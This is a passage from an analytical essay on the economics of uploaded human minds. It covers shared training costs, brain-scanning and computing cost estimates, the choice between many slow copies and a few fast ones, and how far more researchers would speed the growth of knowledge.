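If *x* equals *T*, the right-hand side becomes *f*(1, *I* × *T*ᶜ), which equals *g*(1) × *I* × *T*ᶜ by the first step. Output is therefore proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that *c* is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, doubling both kinds of computing quadruples a developer's output.

In practice, the exchange between training and running works over only a few orders of magnitude, and beyond some point more training no longer improves performance on a given task. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that increasing returns can continue despite this narrow range as long as training and running grow together, though not indefinitely. They also assume that prices stay constant as output rises, although a large increase in the supply of a product normally lowers its price.

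Erdil and Besiroglu contrast artificial intelligence with human workers, who benefit from innovation but can't be replicated. Uploads would be human minds that can be replicated. The factor *I* applies easily to them, since twice as many copies can do twice as much work if there is enough of it, but the factor *T*ᶜ applies much less well.

An artificial intelligence improves with more training largely because its makers can also make it bigger. An upload's brain has a fixed size, takes in information at a limited rate, and uses about the same computing power when it studies as when it works. Thirty years of training therefore costs about as much in hardware as thirty years of work. If 1,000 copies of the trained upload then work for 40 years each, training accounts for less than 0.1% of the computing. The owner would gladly spend more on training, but the brain's limits mean that extra spending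 would add little.

A family of copies could buy a broader education. In Jones's model, with ε equal to 1, an inventor whose field has doubled in depth can know as large a part of it as before by studying twice as long. One person would need 24 years of study and early work instead of 12. For a family of 1,000 copies, a second $1 million of training adds about another cent an hour. Such a family could afford to educate a chemist who is also a physicist and a chip designer, the sort of person whose disappearance Jones described. This would reduce the harm from narrowness, if a mind can hold that much and still think well.

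Owners could also train many candidates and copy the best. Hanson says in *The Age of Em* that employers would want workers to be alike in productivity but trainees to differ as much as possible, since a failed trainee costs little and copies of a brilliant one can staff an industry. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of ten trainees will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Training 100 candidates at $1 million each costs $100 million, or an eighth of a cent per hour of work if a million copies of the best one each work a full career. Each tenfold increase in candidates costs ten times as much and brings a smaller improvement than the last.

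The size of *c* determines how quickly growth accelerates in Epoch AI's toy economy, where artificial intelligences build computer chips and all the chips go into training and running more of them. Every doubling of the stock of chips eventually multiplies the growth rate by 2ᶜ. If *c* is 1, the growth rate doubles each time. If *c* were 0.1 for uploads, the growth rate would rise by 7% with each doubling of the stock, and if *c* were zero, growth would be fast but steady. Nobody has measured *c* for human education. The reasons for thinking it is small also suggest that an economy of uploads would gain less from "train once, deploy many" than an economy of artificial intelligences.

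### What each copy still has to learn

The one-cent figure assumes that a copy needs no training of its own. In most jobs it would need some. A chemist who joins a new laboratory has to find out how the instruments behave, which records she can trust and whom to ask, and her copy would have to as well. If *S* is the cost of the shared training, *n* the number of copies, *P* the cost of what each copy must learn for itself, and *H* the hours it works afterwards, then training adds

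(*S*/*n* + *P*) / *H*

to the cost of an hour. Suppose *P* is $20,000, which might cover a few months of settling in. Over a full career of 80,000 hours, the 1,000 copies then cost 26 cents an hour in training instead of one cent, and nearly all of it is for settling in. If each copy stays in the laboratory for only a year, the figure is $10.50, almost as much as for the original chemist. Sharing makes the first term tiny and leaves the second as it was.

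An employer can avoid the cost of training a new worker by copying someone who already works there. A copied chemist knows the laboratory as well as the original did when the copy was made. Hanson expects uploads to do most of their work through "spurs", copies that start with the working day and end or retire when it is over. He estimates that spurs would cut costs by a factor of two or three but give up the chance to learn from the task.

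Much experience can be lost when copies end. In a 2012 talk, Hanson described a plumber who makes 1,000 copies every morning. Each spends two hours on a repair, and then all but one of them end. The survivor has the rest of the day off and remembers a pleasant life with two hours of work a day. Customers have received 2,000 hours of plumbing, but the plumber has gained only two hours of experience. Hanson assumes that nobody can merge copies once they have diverged, at least in the early period he describes. Whatever the other 999 learned is lost unless they told someone or wrote it down, and even then the survivor has to learn it the ordinary way. This may be acceptable in plumbing, where many repairs are similar, but in research, everyone else may need to know about an unexpected result from one experiment.

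Research also gives copies a reason to specialise. Once one copy has made a discovery, a second copy adds nothing by making it again, so copies of a chemist would spread out over different problems. Each would then be working at some distance from what the original knew. *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, a study of researchers who change direction, reports that the impact of scientists' work declines as they move further from their past subjects, which suggests that the copies' work would lose impact too.

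An anonymous referee questioned the finding in a review published by The Unjournal, *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025). The referee praised the data but thought the study covered the benefits of changing direction too briefly. The referee also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the decline, and objected to measuring how far a scientist had moved by journal rather than by field. Scientists who change subject may also differ from those who stay. For example, some leave because their old line of work is no longer productive.

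A copied scientist would face the same difficulty in the new subject, but she wouldn't have to give up the old one, because another copy could carry on with it. If retraining in a new specialty costs $250,000 and 20 copies share the expense, it adds about 16 cents an hour per copy over a full career. If every copy needs its own specialty, retraining adds a little over $3 an hour, only a quarter of the $12.50 an hour that a human chemist's training costs. Copies are cheapest when many of them do the same work, which is less useful in research than in most trades. Even so, an upload with a general scientific education would start a new specialty far ahead of a newborn child.

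### Stale knowledge and old minds

A saved mind knows nothing that happened after it was saved. A chemist saved this year and started up ten years from now would have ten years of results to catch up on. If her training stays useful for only five years of work instead of forty, the shared cost rises from about one cent an hour to ten, which is still very little. The greater nuisance is that every copy has to do its own reading. An owner could let one copy read for a month, copy it again, and end or retire the others, but everything the others had experienced that month would be lost.

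Fast copies partly avoid the problem. Hanson thinks that uploads running at a thousand times human speed could finish a career before their jobs changed, whereas slower ones could not. At that speed, 40 years of experience take about two weeks. But a large community of fast researchers would produce new results quickly, so the gain is smaller for anyone whose job is to know the latest results.

Old minds might also lose the ability to learn. In 1994 Hanson supposed that this could happen after a few hundred or a thousand years of subjective time, or that uploads might go mad in some unknown way. Investors would then pay to train only backups saved before a critical age. In *The Age of Em* he expects minds to become too inflexible to compete within a few subjective centuries, and on The Jim Rutt Show he gave a figure of roughly one century. These figures are guesses, since nobody has observed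 a mind much older than a hundred. Hanson expects the decline because, he argues, complex systems that adapt to one environment generally become harder to adapt to another.

An owner also has to choose the age at which to save a mind. Hanson expects most uploads to be near the age of peak productivity, which he puts at 50 or more. Evidence on work in general gives him some support. *Cognitive Aging Not a Barrier to Working Longer*, from the Center for Retirement Research at Boston College, explains that people think more slowly as they age but know more, and that studies pooling many occupations find practically no link between age and productivity. *Age Bias is Still the Default at Work*, a second-hand report of recent findings on Slashdot, puts the peak of overall functioning between 55 and 60. Older people who do badly at work often leave, so comparisons of workers by age may overstate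 how productive older people are.

Research may be an exception, since Jones's great innovators did not become more productive after early middle age. But the owner of an uploaded chemist could save the upload at 40, let a copy work until 50, and then start again from the saved version. She could repeat this short productive span any number of times, but the saved knowledge would be more out of date at each restart, so eventually it would be better to train somebody new.

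An economy of copied minds would therefore still need some young people. In 2012 Hanson thought there would be little demand for children, because an owner could retrain a copy of an adult instead. In *The Age of Em* he expects the first people scanned to be at the height of their careers and later ones to be young, because young people learn better. Children are rare in the society he describes, and often famous, because so many future copies will share their childhood memories.

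### What the owner charges

Cheap training makes research cheaper only if the saving reaches the people who pay for research. Hanson noted in 1994 that a family of copies has to charge more than its running cost to recover the cost of training. For 1,000 chemists, this adds about a cent an hour, but the owner may be able to charge far more.

Suppose a copy costs $5 an hour to run, and only one family of uploads can do a certain kind of chemistry. Human chemists charge $75 an hour for the same work. The owner can charge $74 and still win every customer, and in that case the laboratory pays almost what it did before. She might earn more by charging less, if customers would buy many more hours at a lower price. The standard formula for a seller without rivals is

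price = cost × *e* / (*e* − 1)

where *e*, which must be greater than 1, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If *e* is 2, the best price is $10. If it is 1.1, the formula gives $55. The price of research would fall in either case, but in the second most of the saving would go to the owner.

The talent that makes a mind worth copying also gives the owner of the copies this power. Anyone can compete with copies of a competent chemist by training another one. But if only one person in the world can do what Faggin did, whoever controls that person's file has no rivals until somebody else learns how.

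Rival families would push the price down but might not recover the cost of training. Once two owners have each spent $1 million training equally good chemists, each can win customers by undercutting the other, until both charge little more than the cost of running the copies. An investor who foresees this will hesitate to train the second chemist. Human students would have just as little reason to study chemistry for the pay. The families might have to sign up customers before training starts, or expect to stay ahead of rivals long enough to recover the cost.

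In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that almost all wages would fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and supporting utilities once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. The price a laboratory paid for an hour of a researcher's thought would then depend mainly on the cost of the computer, and training would hardly affect it.

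## Running cost and speed: many slow copies or a few fast ones

Every copy needs a computer for each hour it thinks. Scanning and modelling the original brain is a one-time cost that, like the cost of training, can be spread across the copies.

### Scanning and modelling one brain

A connectome is a complete map of a brain's nerve cells and their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues count about ten connectomes for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has some 300 neurons, and a few for the adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 in its brain. Several teams have scanned the whole brain of a larval zebrafish and are still correcting the reconstructions. The largest densely mapped piece of a mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Researchers are now trying to map ten cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3% of the mouse brain. In a human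 sample of about one cubic millimetre, researchers have fully checked 104 of roughly 16,000 cells.

Checking used to look like the main expense in mapping a brain. Software that traces a neuron through thousands of images sometimes breaks it in two or joins it to a neighbour, and a person has to find the mistakes. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron and can take 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, estimated that imaging a mouse connectome would cost $200 million to $300 million and checking it would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion.

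Schons, who led the 2025 report, now thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, though elsewhere in his essay he puts the first one in the low hundreds of millions. He cites three advances. A tracing program from Google Research cuts human checking about eightyfold. The non-profit E11 Bio labels each neuron with its own combination of proteins, which makes neighbours easier to tell apart. Researchers can also swell brain tissue to twenty times its size, so ordinary light microscopes can pick out the connections.

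Schons multiplies these costs by a thousand for a human brain. At present prices for microscopes and storage, the first connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. He guesses that the first working human emulation might cost tens of billions of dollars and arrive by the late 2040s, but says the cost could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also puts human emulation a few decades away, but that estimate is hardly independent, because one of the institute's scientists worked on the 2025 report.

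A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly each responds. Researchers need recordings from a living brain to measure that. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons. In mammals, modellers will probably have to infer much of a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry, and nobody yet knows how well that works.

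A good map of a fruit fly's brain has been enough to reproduce some of its activity. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, modelled all the neurons in a fly's brain, fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, and got activity that roughly matched that of real flies. But the group had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it wouldn't interfere, and the model couldn't learn, which an uploaded researcher would have to do to be of much use.

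Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because modellers will have to combine data from many brains. A generic brain would not be an upload in the sense used here, and it wouldn't contain any particular chemist's training. Its owners would have to educate it first. They could then copy it, but they would lose the advantage of starting with the best chemist alive.

If scanning and modelling a chemist cost $20 billion, and 1,000 copies each worked 80,000 hours, the scan would add $250 to the cost of every hour. With a million copies, it would add 25 cents. At that price an owner would scan very few people and copy each many times. Scanning the 1,000 competing originals that Hanson expects in *The Age of Em* would cost $20 trillion, so competition could not bring wages down to the cost of hardware until scanning became far cheaper.

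### The price of an hour of thought

In 1994 Hanson assumed that running a brain at its normal speed would take 10¹⁵ instructions per second and 10¹⁵ bits of fast memory. The research group AI Impacts (2015) lists much higher figures from the roadmap for brain emulation that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom published in 2008. Participants in their workshop thought three levels of detail were most plausible, and the roadmap's estimates for these are 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ operations per second.

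At the first level, the model represents each neuron as a simple unit that adds up its inputs and fires. At the second, it divides each neuron into many small compartments and tracks the electrical currents through them. At the third, it also tracks the chemicals inside the cell.

To convert these figures to dollars, suppose that a graphics processor, the kind of chip that now runs most artificial intelligence, rents for $3 an hour and performs 10¹⁵ operations per second. Both numbers are round assumptions, and one instruction is counted as one operation. The next table compares the results with the $75 an hour the chemist charged in the earlier examples. For the last column, the price of computing is assumed to halve every two years, as in Hanson's growth model.

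| Estimate | Operations per second | Processors | Cost per subjective hour | Compared with $75 | Years until it costs $75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1994 assumption) | 10¹⁵ | 1 | $3 | 1/25 | already cheaper |
| Middle (simple neurons) | 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | $3,000 | 40 times | 11 |
| High (electrical currents) | 10²² | 10 million | $30 million | 400,000 times | 37 |
| Highest (cell chemistry) | 10²⁵ | 10 billion | $30 billion | 400 million times | 57 |

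Estimates of the cost of running a copy range over ten orders of magnitude, almost entirely because nobody knows how much detail a brain model needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question. On the lowest estimate, copies would be cheap to run today if anyone knew how to make them. On the highest, they would be too expensive for most of this century, even if computing kept getting cheaper at the same rate.

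The roadmap also estimated when $1 million would buy enough hardware, and AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reproduces the dates. A $1 million machine that runs day and night for four years costs about $29 an hour before electricity, so a copy would become cheaper than the chemist in roughly these years. The roadmap gave 2019 for simple neurons if prices followed the trend in supercomputers and 2042 if they followed the trend in ordinary computers. It gave 2033 and 2068 for electrical currents, and 2044 and 2087 for cell chemistry. The 2019 date was too optimistic, since a thousand processors at $3 an hour still cost about $105 million over four years.

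Some evidence supports a figure as low as Hanson's, but it concerns a different question. AI Impacts cites Eric Drexler, who compared what computers and parts of the brain can do on similar narrow tasks. He concluded that machines performing 10¹⁵ operations per second exceed the brain's basic functional capacity. An engineer who understood what a piece of brain was for might replace it with a program that does the same job with much less computation. Uploading is appealing because it doesn't require that understanding, but without it the computer has to simulate the brain's own mechanism, however inefficient that is.

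Recent estimates for simple neurons also disagree. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 300,000 to 4 million operations per second for each neuron in a mouse. If the 86 billion neurons in a human brain needed the same, the total would be about 3 × 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which would cost $80 to $1,000 an hour. Schons's later essay gives about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 20,000 processors, which would cost $60,000 an hour.

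All these figures are for hours when the upload is running, but a person works only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. If an upload needs as much sleep and leisure as a human, and its computer runs throughout, each hour of work requires more than four hours of computing. The spurs that Hanson describes would avoid most of the extra computing, because they start out rested and end before they tire.

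### Memory and data transfer

The table counts only arithmetic operations, but according to Zanichelli and colleagues, the main hardware limits on models of mammalian brains are now memory capacity and how fast data moves between chips.

Hanson's 10¹⁵ bits come to 125 terabytes. The largest memory on a single graphics processor in the 2025 report is 288 gigabytes, so the upload would need about 434 processors just to hold its state, which would raise the cost from $3 an hour to $1,300. Memory also dominates the recent estimates. At the 15 to 30 kilobytes per neuron that Zanichelli and colleagues use for the mouse, a human brain would fill 4,500 to 9,000 of these processors and cost $13,000 to $27,000 an hour.

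The 434 processors can do 434 times as much arithmetic as Hanson's upload needs to run at human speed. If the owner could use all that capacity, the upload would think 434 times as fast as a human, and each subjective hour would again cost $3.

In practice the chips would spend most of their time waiting for data. If each chip can read its whole memory 25 times a second, but the model has to update every synapse 1,000 times a second, the upload runs at a fortieth of human speed and a subjective hour costs $52,000. Programmers can avoid much of this work by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, but the signals still have to travel between chips.

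In the largest attempt so far, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons in 2024 on about 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that the simulation ran at 1/120 of natural speed, mainly because of delays in communication between the processors. Five minutes of brain time took ten hours. At $3 per processor per hour, an hour of brain time would cost about $5 million. The researchers had guessed most of the wiring from a coarse MRI scan and had given each neuron only 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

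Hardware designed to run human brains could cost much less to use. Engineers have had little reason to design such chips, but a product that replaced highly paid workers would give them one. For now, though, $3 is closer to a lower limit on the cost of the arithmetic than to an estimate of a copy's total cost.

### A hundred copies or one fast one

An owner with a larger budget can buy more copies or run one copy faster. Hanson argued in 1996 that the important quantity was "brain cost per speed", meaning the cost of a mind divided by how fast it thinks. If a copy at human speed costs $10 an hour and one at 100 times human speed costs $1,000 an hour, both cost $10 per subjective hour, so a hundred slow copies do as much thinking as the fast one for the same money.

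One copy running a hundred times as fast can do the work of a hundred slow copies in the same time by taking their tasks in turn. But if each step of a task depends on the one before, a hundred slow copies finish no sooner than one. A mathematician can't start on the second half of a proof until she knows what the first half has established. So if cost were proportional to speed, it would usually be better to buy speed, and Hanson's guess that slow brains would be the usual case would need other support.

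Computer engineers measure the limit on dividing up work with Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a fraction *p* of a job can be split among *n* workers and the rest has to proceed in sequence, the workers finish it faster than one worker would by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*).

Suppose a project would take one chemist 1,000 days, and 900 days of that work can be divided among copies. A hundred copies running at human speed would need 9 days for that part and 100 days for the rest, finishing in 109 days, or about nine times faster. A million copies would still need at least 100 days. One copy running at 100 times human speed would finish the whole project in 10 days.

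The same law applies inside the computer. A brain model is divided among many chips, and adding chips doesn't reduce the time spent exchanging signals. Suppose that at human speed the chips spend nine tenths of their time on arithmetic and one tenth on exchanging signals. With 100 times as many chips, the arithmetic takes a hundredth of the time, but the exchange takes as long as before. The upload runs only about nine times faster, although it costs 100 times as much.

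The chemist's project again takes 109 days, so the owner gains nothing by choosing speed over numbers. She does better with a mixture of the two. If she makes ten copies and gives each ten times the basic hardware, each runs about five times faster than a human.

| How the owner spends the same budget | Days if speed is proportional to hardware | Days if a tenth of the time goes on exchanging signals |
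|---|---|---|
| 100 copies at human speed | 109 | 109 |
| 10 copies with 10 times the hardware each | 19 | 36 |
| 1 copy with 100 times the hardware | 10 | 109 |

The best mixture depends on the project and the machine, but neither extreme is likely to be best for work with both kinds of steps. Memory is another reason to avoid very slow copies. Once a hundred copies have become different through experience, they need close to a hundred times as much memory as one fast copy.

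### Meetings, experiments and colleagues

The example leaves out the time copies would spend sharing results, which is why Clemmensen preferred fast uploads in 1996. If each of 100 copies spent one minute a day on every other copy's results, it would lose 99 minutes, or about a fifth of an eight-hour day. With 500 copies, this would take the whole day. Organisations avoid this problem by dividing into teams and circulating summaries, and copies of one chemist would have less to explain to each other than strangers do. Still, a single fast mind wouldn't need to share its results with other copies.

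A fast copy would also accumulate more experience than any slow one. After a year, a copy running at 100 times human speed has a hundred more years of experience, while a hundred copies at human speed have one more year each and nobody can combine their memories. The fast copy could complete the chemist's twelve years of training in about six weeks, apart from whatever she has to learn from slower people and equipment. But within about a year it might grow too old to learn, if Hanson is right that minds lose their flexibility after roughly a subjective century.

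Sandberg thought that extra people are a poor substitute for extra time in research. In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog post about a talk he had given with Carl Shulman, he suggested that 10,000 people working on artificial intelligence for one year probably couldn't beat 1,000 people working on it for ten. He offered no measurements. If he is right, an owner who wants ten years of progress in one year should run 1,000 uploads at ten times human speed rather than 10,000 at human speed, provided their experiments can keep up.

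Experiments often can't be sped up. Suppose the chemist's project also includes 500 days of waiting for reactions and tests, each of which depends on the result of the last. Then 100 slow copies finish in 609 days, and one copy at 100 times human speed finishes in 510. The owner can save money by pausing the fast copy while a test runs.

Extra copies help more if the tests are independent. A hundred copies with a hundred benches can run them all at once and cut the waiting to five days. A fast copy could set up the same tests one after another, but its hands couldn't keep up with its thinking. Hanson calculated in 1994 that a human-shaped body able to keep up with a mind running 260 times faster would be about 7 millimetres tall, which is too small to lift a flask. For work that needs constant attention at an ordinary bench, an owner would do better with many copies at human speed.

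Colleagues also affect the choice of speed. Hanson thought that as uploads became a larger part of the economy, whole communities of them would settle on a faster common speed and then want to live close together. At 100 times human speed, waiting a fifth of a second for a reply from another continent would feel like waiting 20 seconds, which is long enough to spoil a conversation.

Two years after his exchange with Clemmensen, Hanson gave a historical reason to think speed mattered less than people supposed. In a discussion of the ideas of Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer most closely associated with the word "singularity", he noted that progress had accelerated enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). He added that computer processors had become much faster over the past century without much increase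 in the rate of progress. Hal Finney replied that computers might still make up too small a part of the world's thinking for their speed to have a visible effect on progress.

Hanson's first observation shows that growth can accelerate without faster brains, but not what faster brains would do, since nobody has ever had one. Vinge thought that speed alone would make an upload only a weak kind of superhuman, because it would not "become much greater" in itself. That limits which ideas a fast upload could have, but much of research consists of working through ordinary ideas one step at a time.

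Hanson was right to compare minds by cost per unit of speed, but that comparison doesn't by itself favour more copies over faster ones. His preference for many slow brains is most plausible if very fast hardware costs more than its speed is worth, or if fast minds would have to wait for experiments and slower colleagues.

### When hardware comes last

An upload needs adequate scanning, a good enough model of brain tissue, and affordable computers. How suddenly copies become cheap depends on which of the three is ready last.

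If computing power is the last requirement for uploading to be met, the transition is gradual. The economist James Miller described such a case in a 2008 blog post, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He imagined a group with $300 million that rents $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours to prove that an upload works, and he thought the first upload might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. On those figures, an hour's worth of human thought costs $3 million. Nobody would hire the upload at that price, but everybody could see that the price would fall. Miller expected people to change their plans, and governments to start spending trillions, years before uploads took anyone's job.

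If scanning or modelling is the last technology to be ready, computers will keep getting cheaper in the meantime. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined the same possibility for artificial intelligence. Sandberg explained in his summary that a program that arrives early will need nearly all the computing its makers can afford, so they can add copies only as hardware improves. If it arrives late, hardware will be cheap and plentiful, and its makers can immediately run many copies or very fast ones. He called this surplus a "hardware overhang" and said it applied to brain emulations too. Salamon (2011) likewise expected that if software was the last obstacle to artificial intelligence, there might be enough hardware to run it much faster than a human mind.

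Present hardware prices suggest how large the overhang could be. On the assumptions used here, Schons's 20,000 processors cost $60,000 an hour. If that price halves every two years, it will be about $29 in 2048, and a first human emulation completed then would immediately be cheaper to run than the chemist. If neuroscientists take another 20 years, the price falls to 3 cents. Schons thinks collecting data is the main obstacle at present, which makes such an overhang plausible for models with simple neurons.

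But the amount of computing an upload needs depends on how detailed the model must be. If it has to track the electrical currents inside each neuron, the table's $30 million an hour falls only to about $15,000 by 2048, and hardware is the last technology to be ready after all. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) allowed for this by simulating many possible histories with different levels of detail. He found a significant chance that emulation, if it is possible at all, will arrive before 2064. When emulation arrived early in the simulations, a less detailed model was more likely to have been enough. When it arrived late, a shortage of computing was more likely. In 2010 he had thought it hard to argue that artificial intelligence could arrive both late and gradually. Uploads could easily arrive that way, because a brain that is harder to model may also take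 more computing to run.

If the breakthrough in scanning came late, computers might already be cheap enough to run millions of copies while scanning a single person still cost billions of dollars. The number of uploaded workers could then rise very quickly, but they would all be copies of a small number of people.

### After the first upload works

Hanson expected the cost of running an upload to keep falling for a while even if hardware did not improve. In his 2008 post "Emulations Go Foom", he predicted that the first successful project would begin with as detailed a model as it could afford and then try many ways of simplifying it, checking each time that the upload stayed sane. He expected savings of several orders of magnitude to come easily, but further savings to quickly become difficult. The project would start selling its uploads' labour once they cost less than some profession's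 wages.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in the debate, doubted that anyone could save so much without understanding how the brain works. Hanson replied that the first model would probably be far more detailed than it had to be. According to the roadmap's figures, if engineers started with a model of electrical currents and then discovered that simple neurons were enough, the cost would fall by a factor of 10,000. Computer makers would need about 27 years to cut the cost that much if they halved it every two years.

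Carl Shulman answered Hanson the same day that a project in this position would do better to keep its uploads at work on the model itself. Once an uploaded engineer costs less than a human one, he argued, expert staff are no longer the scarce resource, and the project needs only more computers. This is Hanson's own argument about trained minds, applied to a single industry. Shulman wrote it as

*ds*/*dt* = *h* × *e*(*s*)

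where *s* is the number of researcher-years that have gone into improving the model, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of researchers that each unit of hardware can run. As *s* grows, the engineers find savings, *e* rises, and the same hardware runs more engineers.

The outcome depends on how *e* responds to *s*. Suppose *e* rises in proportion to *s*, and the project has enough hardware for *s* to double every year. With ten times the hardware, *s* would double every five weeks and continue at that rate. If *e* instead rises only with the square root of *s*, each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the one before. If the first takes five weeks, the tenth takes more than two years. Shulman expected a project with access to a country's server farms to see an explosive improvement. Hanson predicted that the easy savings would soon run out, which corresponds to an *e*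 that rises steeply and then levels off. Neither had data on the savings available in a brain model, and there are still no such data.

Hanson also objected that a project using its uploads in-house gives up what it could have earned by hiring them out. Shulman replied that a project with sole knowledge of a cheap method would get a far higher return on research than anyone else. Miller pointed out that a rival with good prospects could borrow the money to catch up. This part of the dispute is mostly about whether one project could get far ahead of the rest. World research would get cheaper either way, but later if the leader kept its uploads to itself.

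Even if the cost of running a copy fell suddenly, the number of researchers would at first be limited by the computers that already existed. Suppose there were 20 million suitable processors in the world. If each copy needed 20,000 of them, as in Schons's estimate, there would be room for 1,000 copies. If better software reduced that to 25, the number the chemist's $75 an hour would rent, there would be room for 800,000. After that, the number of copies could grow only as fast as factories made more chips or engineers reduced the number each copy needed.

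## Whether more researchers produce more knowledge

Copying could give the world many more researchers. How much more they would discover depends on how well researchers can work in parallel and on whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. The research production function combines these two effects.

### The research production function

In its usual form, the function is

new ideas per year = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^φ

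where *L* is the number of researchers, *A* is the stock of ideas they can draw on, and δ is a constant.

The duplication parameter, λ, measures how much extra researchers add. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they produce each year if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ is 0.5. λ is probably below 1, because some researchers find the same things as others and all of them spend time keeping up with each other's results. An employer who wants many more researchers also has to hire less able ones. Copying would avoid this decline in ability, since the thousandth copy of a chemist is as able as the first, but copies might repeat each other's work more often.

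The spillover parameter, φ, measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. If it is positive, existing ideas help researchers find new ones, as calculus helped physicists. If it is negative, each discovery makes the next one harder, because earlier researchers have already made the easy ones.

Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of knowledge, *g*:

*g* = δ × *L*^λ / *A*^(1−φ)

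As long as φ is below 1, the denominator rises as ideas accumulate, and growth slows down unless the number of researchers also rises. Growth holds steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction rise at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at a rate *n*, the top grows at λ*n* and the bottom at (1 − φ)*g*. Setting these equal gives

*g* = λ*n* / (1 − φ).

This long-run rate depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. With a thousand times as many researchers, knowledge would eventually grow no faster than before, unless their number also grew faster. Romer's 1990 model is an exception. It in effect sets both λ and φ to 1, so a constant number of researchers keeps knowledge growing at a constant rate, and having more researchers raises that rate.

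### A thousandfold increase

Suppose copying multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand overnight, and the number then stays the same. The yearly flow of ideas immediately rises by a factor of 1,000^λ, which is 32 if λ is 0.5 and 178 if λ is 0.75. From then on growth slows. It is back at its old rate once *A*^(1−φ) has risen as much as *L*^λ did, and by that time the stock of ideas has grown by a factor of

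1,000^(λ/(1−φ)).

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with its results in various industries, products and firms. As Philip Trammell summarized the finding on an Epoch AI podcast, research effort has had to grow about three times as fast as productivity over the last century. If productivity stands for the stock of ideas, this gives an estimate of one third for the economy-wide exponent, λ/(1 − φ). A thousandfold increase in researchers would then multiply knowledge by ten, the cube root of 1,000, before growth returns to its old rate.

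The next table assumes that knowledge grew by 2% a year before the copies arrived. For each value of λ, it uses the value of φ that makes the exponent one third.

| λ | φ | Rise in the yearly flow of ideas | Knowledge after ten years | Growth rate after ten years | Years until growth is back to 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 32 times | 4.8 times | 6% | 32 |
| 0.75 | −1.25 | 178 times | 7.0 times | 4% | 22 |
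| 1 | −2 | 1,000 times | 8.4 times | 3% | 17 |

Without the copies, knowledge growing at 2% a year would take 115 years to increase tenfold. On these figures, a thousandfold increase in researchers therefore produces about a century of ordinary progress, and most of it comes early. The value of λ affects how quickly this progress happens but not the total amount, because with the exponent fixed, a higher λ also means that ideas get harder to find more quickly.

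Knowledge keeps growing quickly only if the number of copies keeps growing. With an exponent of one third, 2% growth in knowledge a year requires 6% more researchers every year, which a human population can't supply forever. In Hanson's later growth model, the number of minds doubles about every ten months, a rate of 83% a year. If a constant share of them did research, knowledge would grow by 28% a year and double every two and a half years for as long as factories could keep up.

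With enough researchers, the formula allows any amount of progress in any length of time. Trammell thinks that can't be right. He argued that there is a limit to how much engineers can improve an assembly line in five minutes, however many a company sends. He uses the formula anyway because it is simple and works well enough for modest changes. A thousandfold increase is far outside the range in which anyone has tested it.

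Trammell added that the formula could also be too pessimistic. One reason for the ceiling is that people are slow to tell each other what they know and have only a faint idea of what others are doing. Writing and the internet have helped, and artificial minds might help more if engineers can make them larger, so that one mind does the work of three or four colleagues. An uploaded brain stays the same size, so uploads would still have to talk to each other.

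More researchers could also run more experiments at the same time. Besiroglu, in his debate with Clancy, gave the example of rocket engineers who launch one design, see it explode and spend a year on the next. With enough staff and money, they could launch a hundred different designs at once. They couldn't use each failure to improve the next design, and many of the rockets would be wasted, but enough simultaneous launches would teach them as much as a series. Clancy considered this speculative. In the formula, the waste is a reason for λ to be below 1, and the disagreement is about how far below.

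### How many people it takes to double a chip

In 1996 Hanson left open two explanations for why computers had not improved faster as companies hired more researchers. Either the extra researchers made little difference, or they helped but the design problem got harder at about the same pace.

According to Bloom and colleagues, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They found rising research effort and falling research productivity everywhere they looked. A follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund, also from 2020, applied the method outside the United States with a similar result, according to the blog Nintil.

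The count supports Hanson's second explanation. If the extra researchers were useful and λ is 1, a company with its early-1970s staff would need 18 times as long for each doubling, or 36 years instead of two. The alternative is that chips would have improved anyway and 17 of every 18 researchers added nothing. Competing companies are unlikely to have paid for them for several decades, although some researchers may have served mainly to get a product out a few months before a rival.

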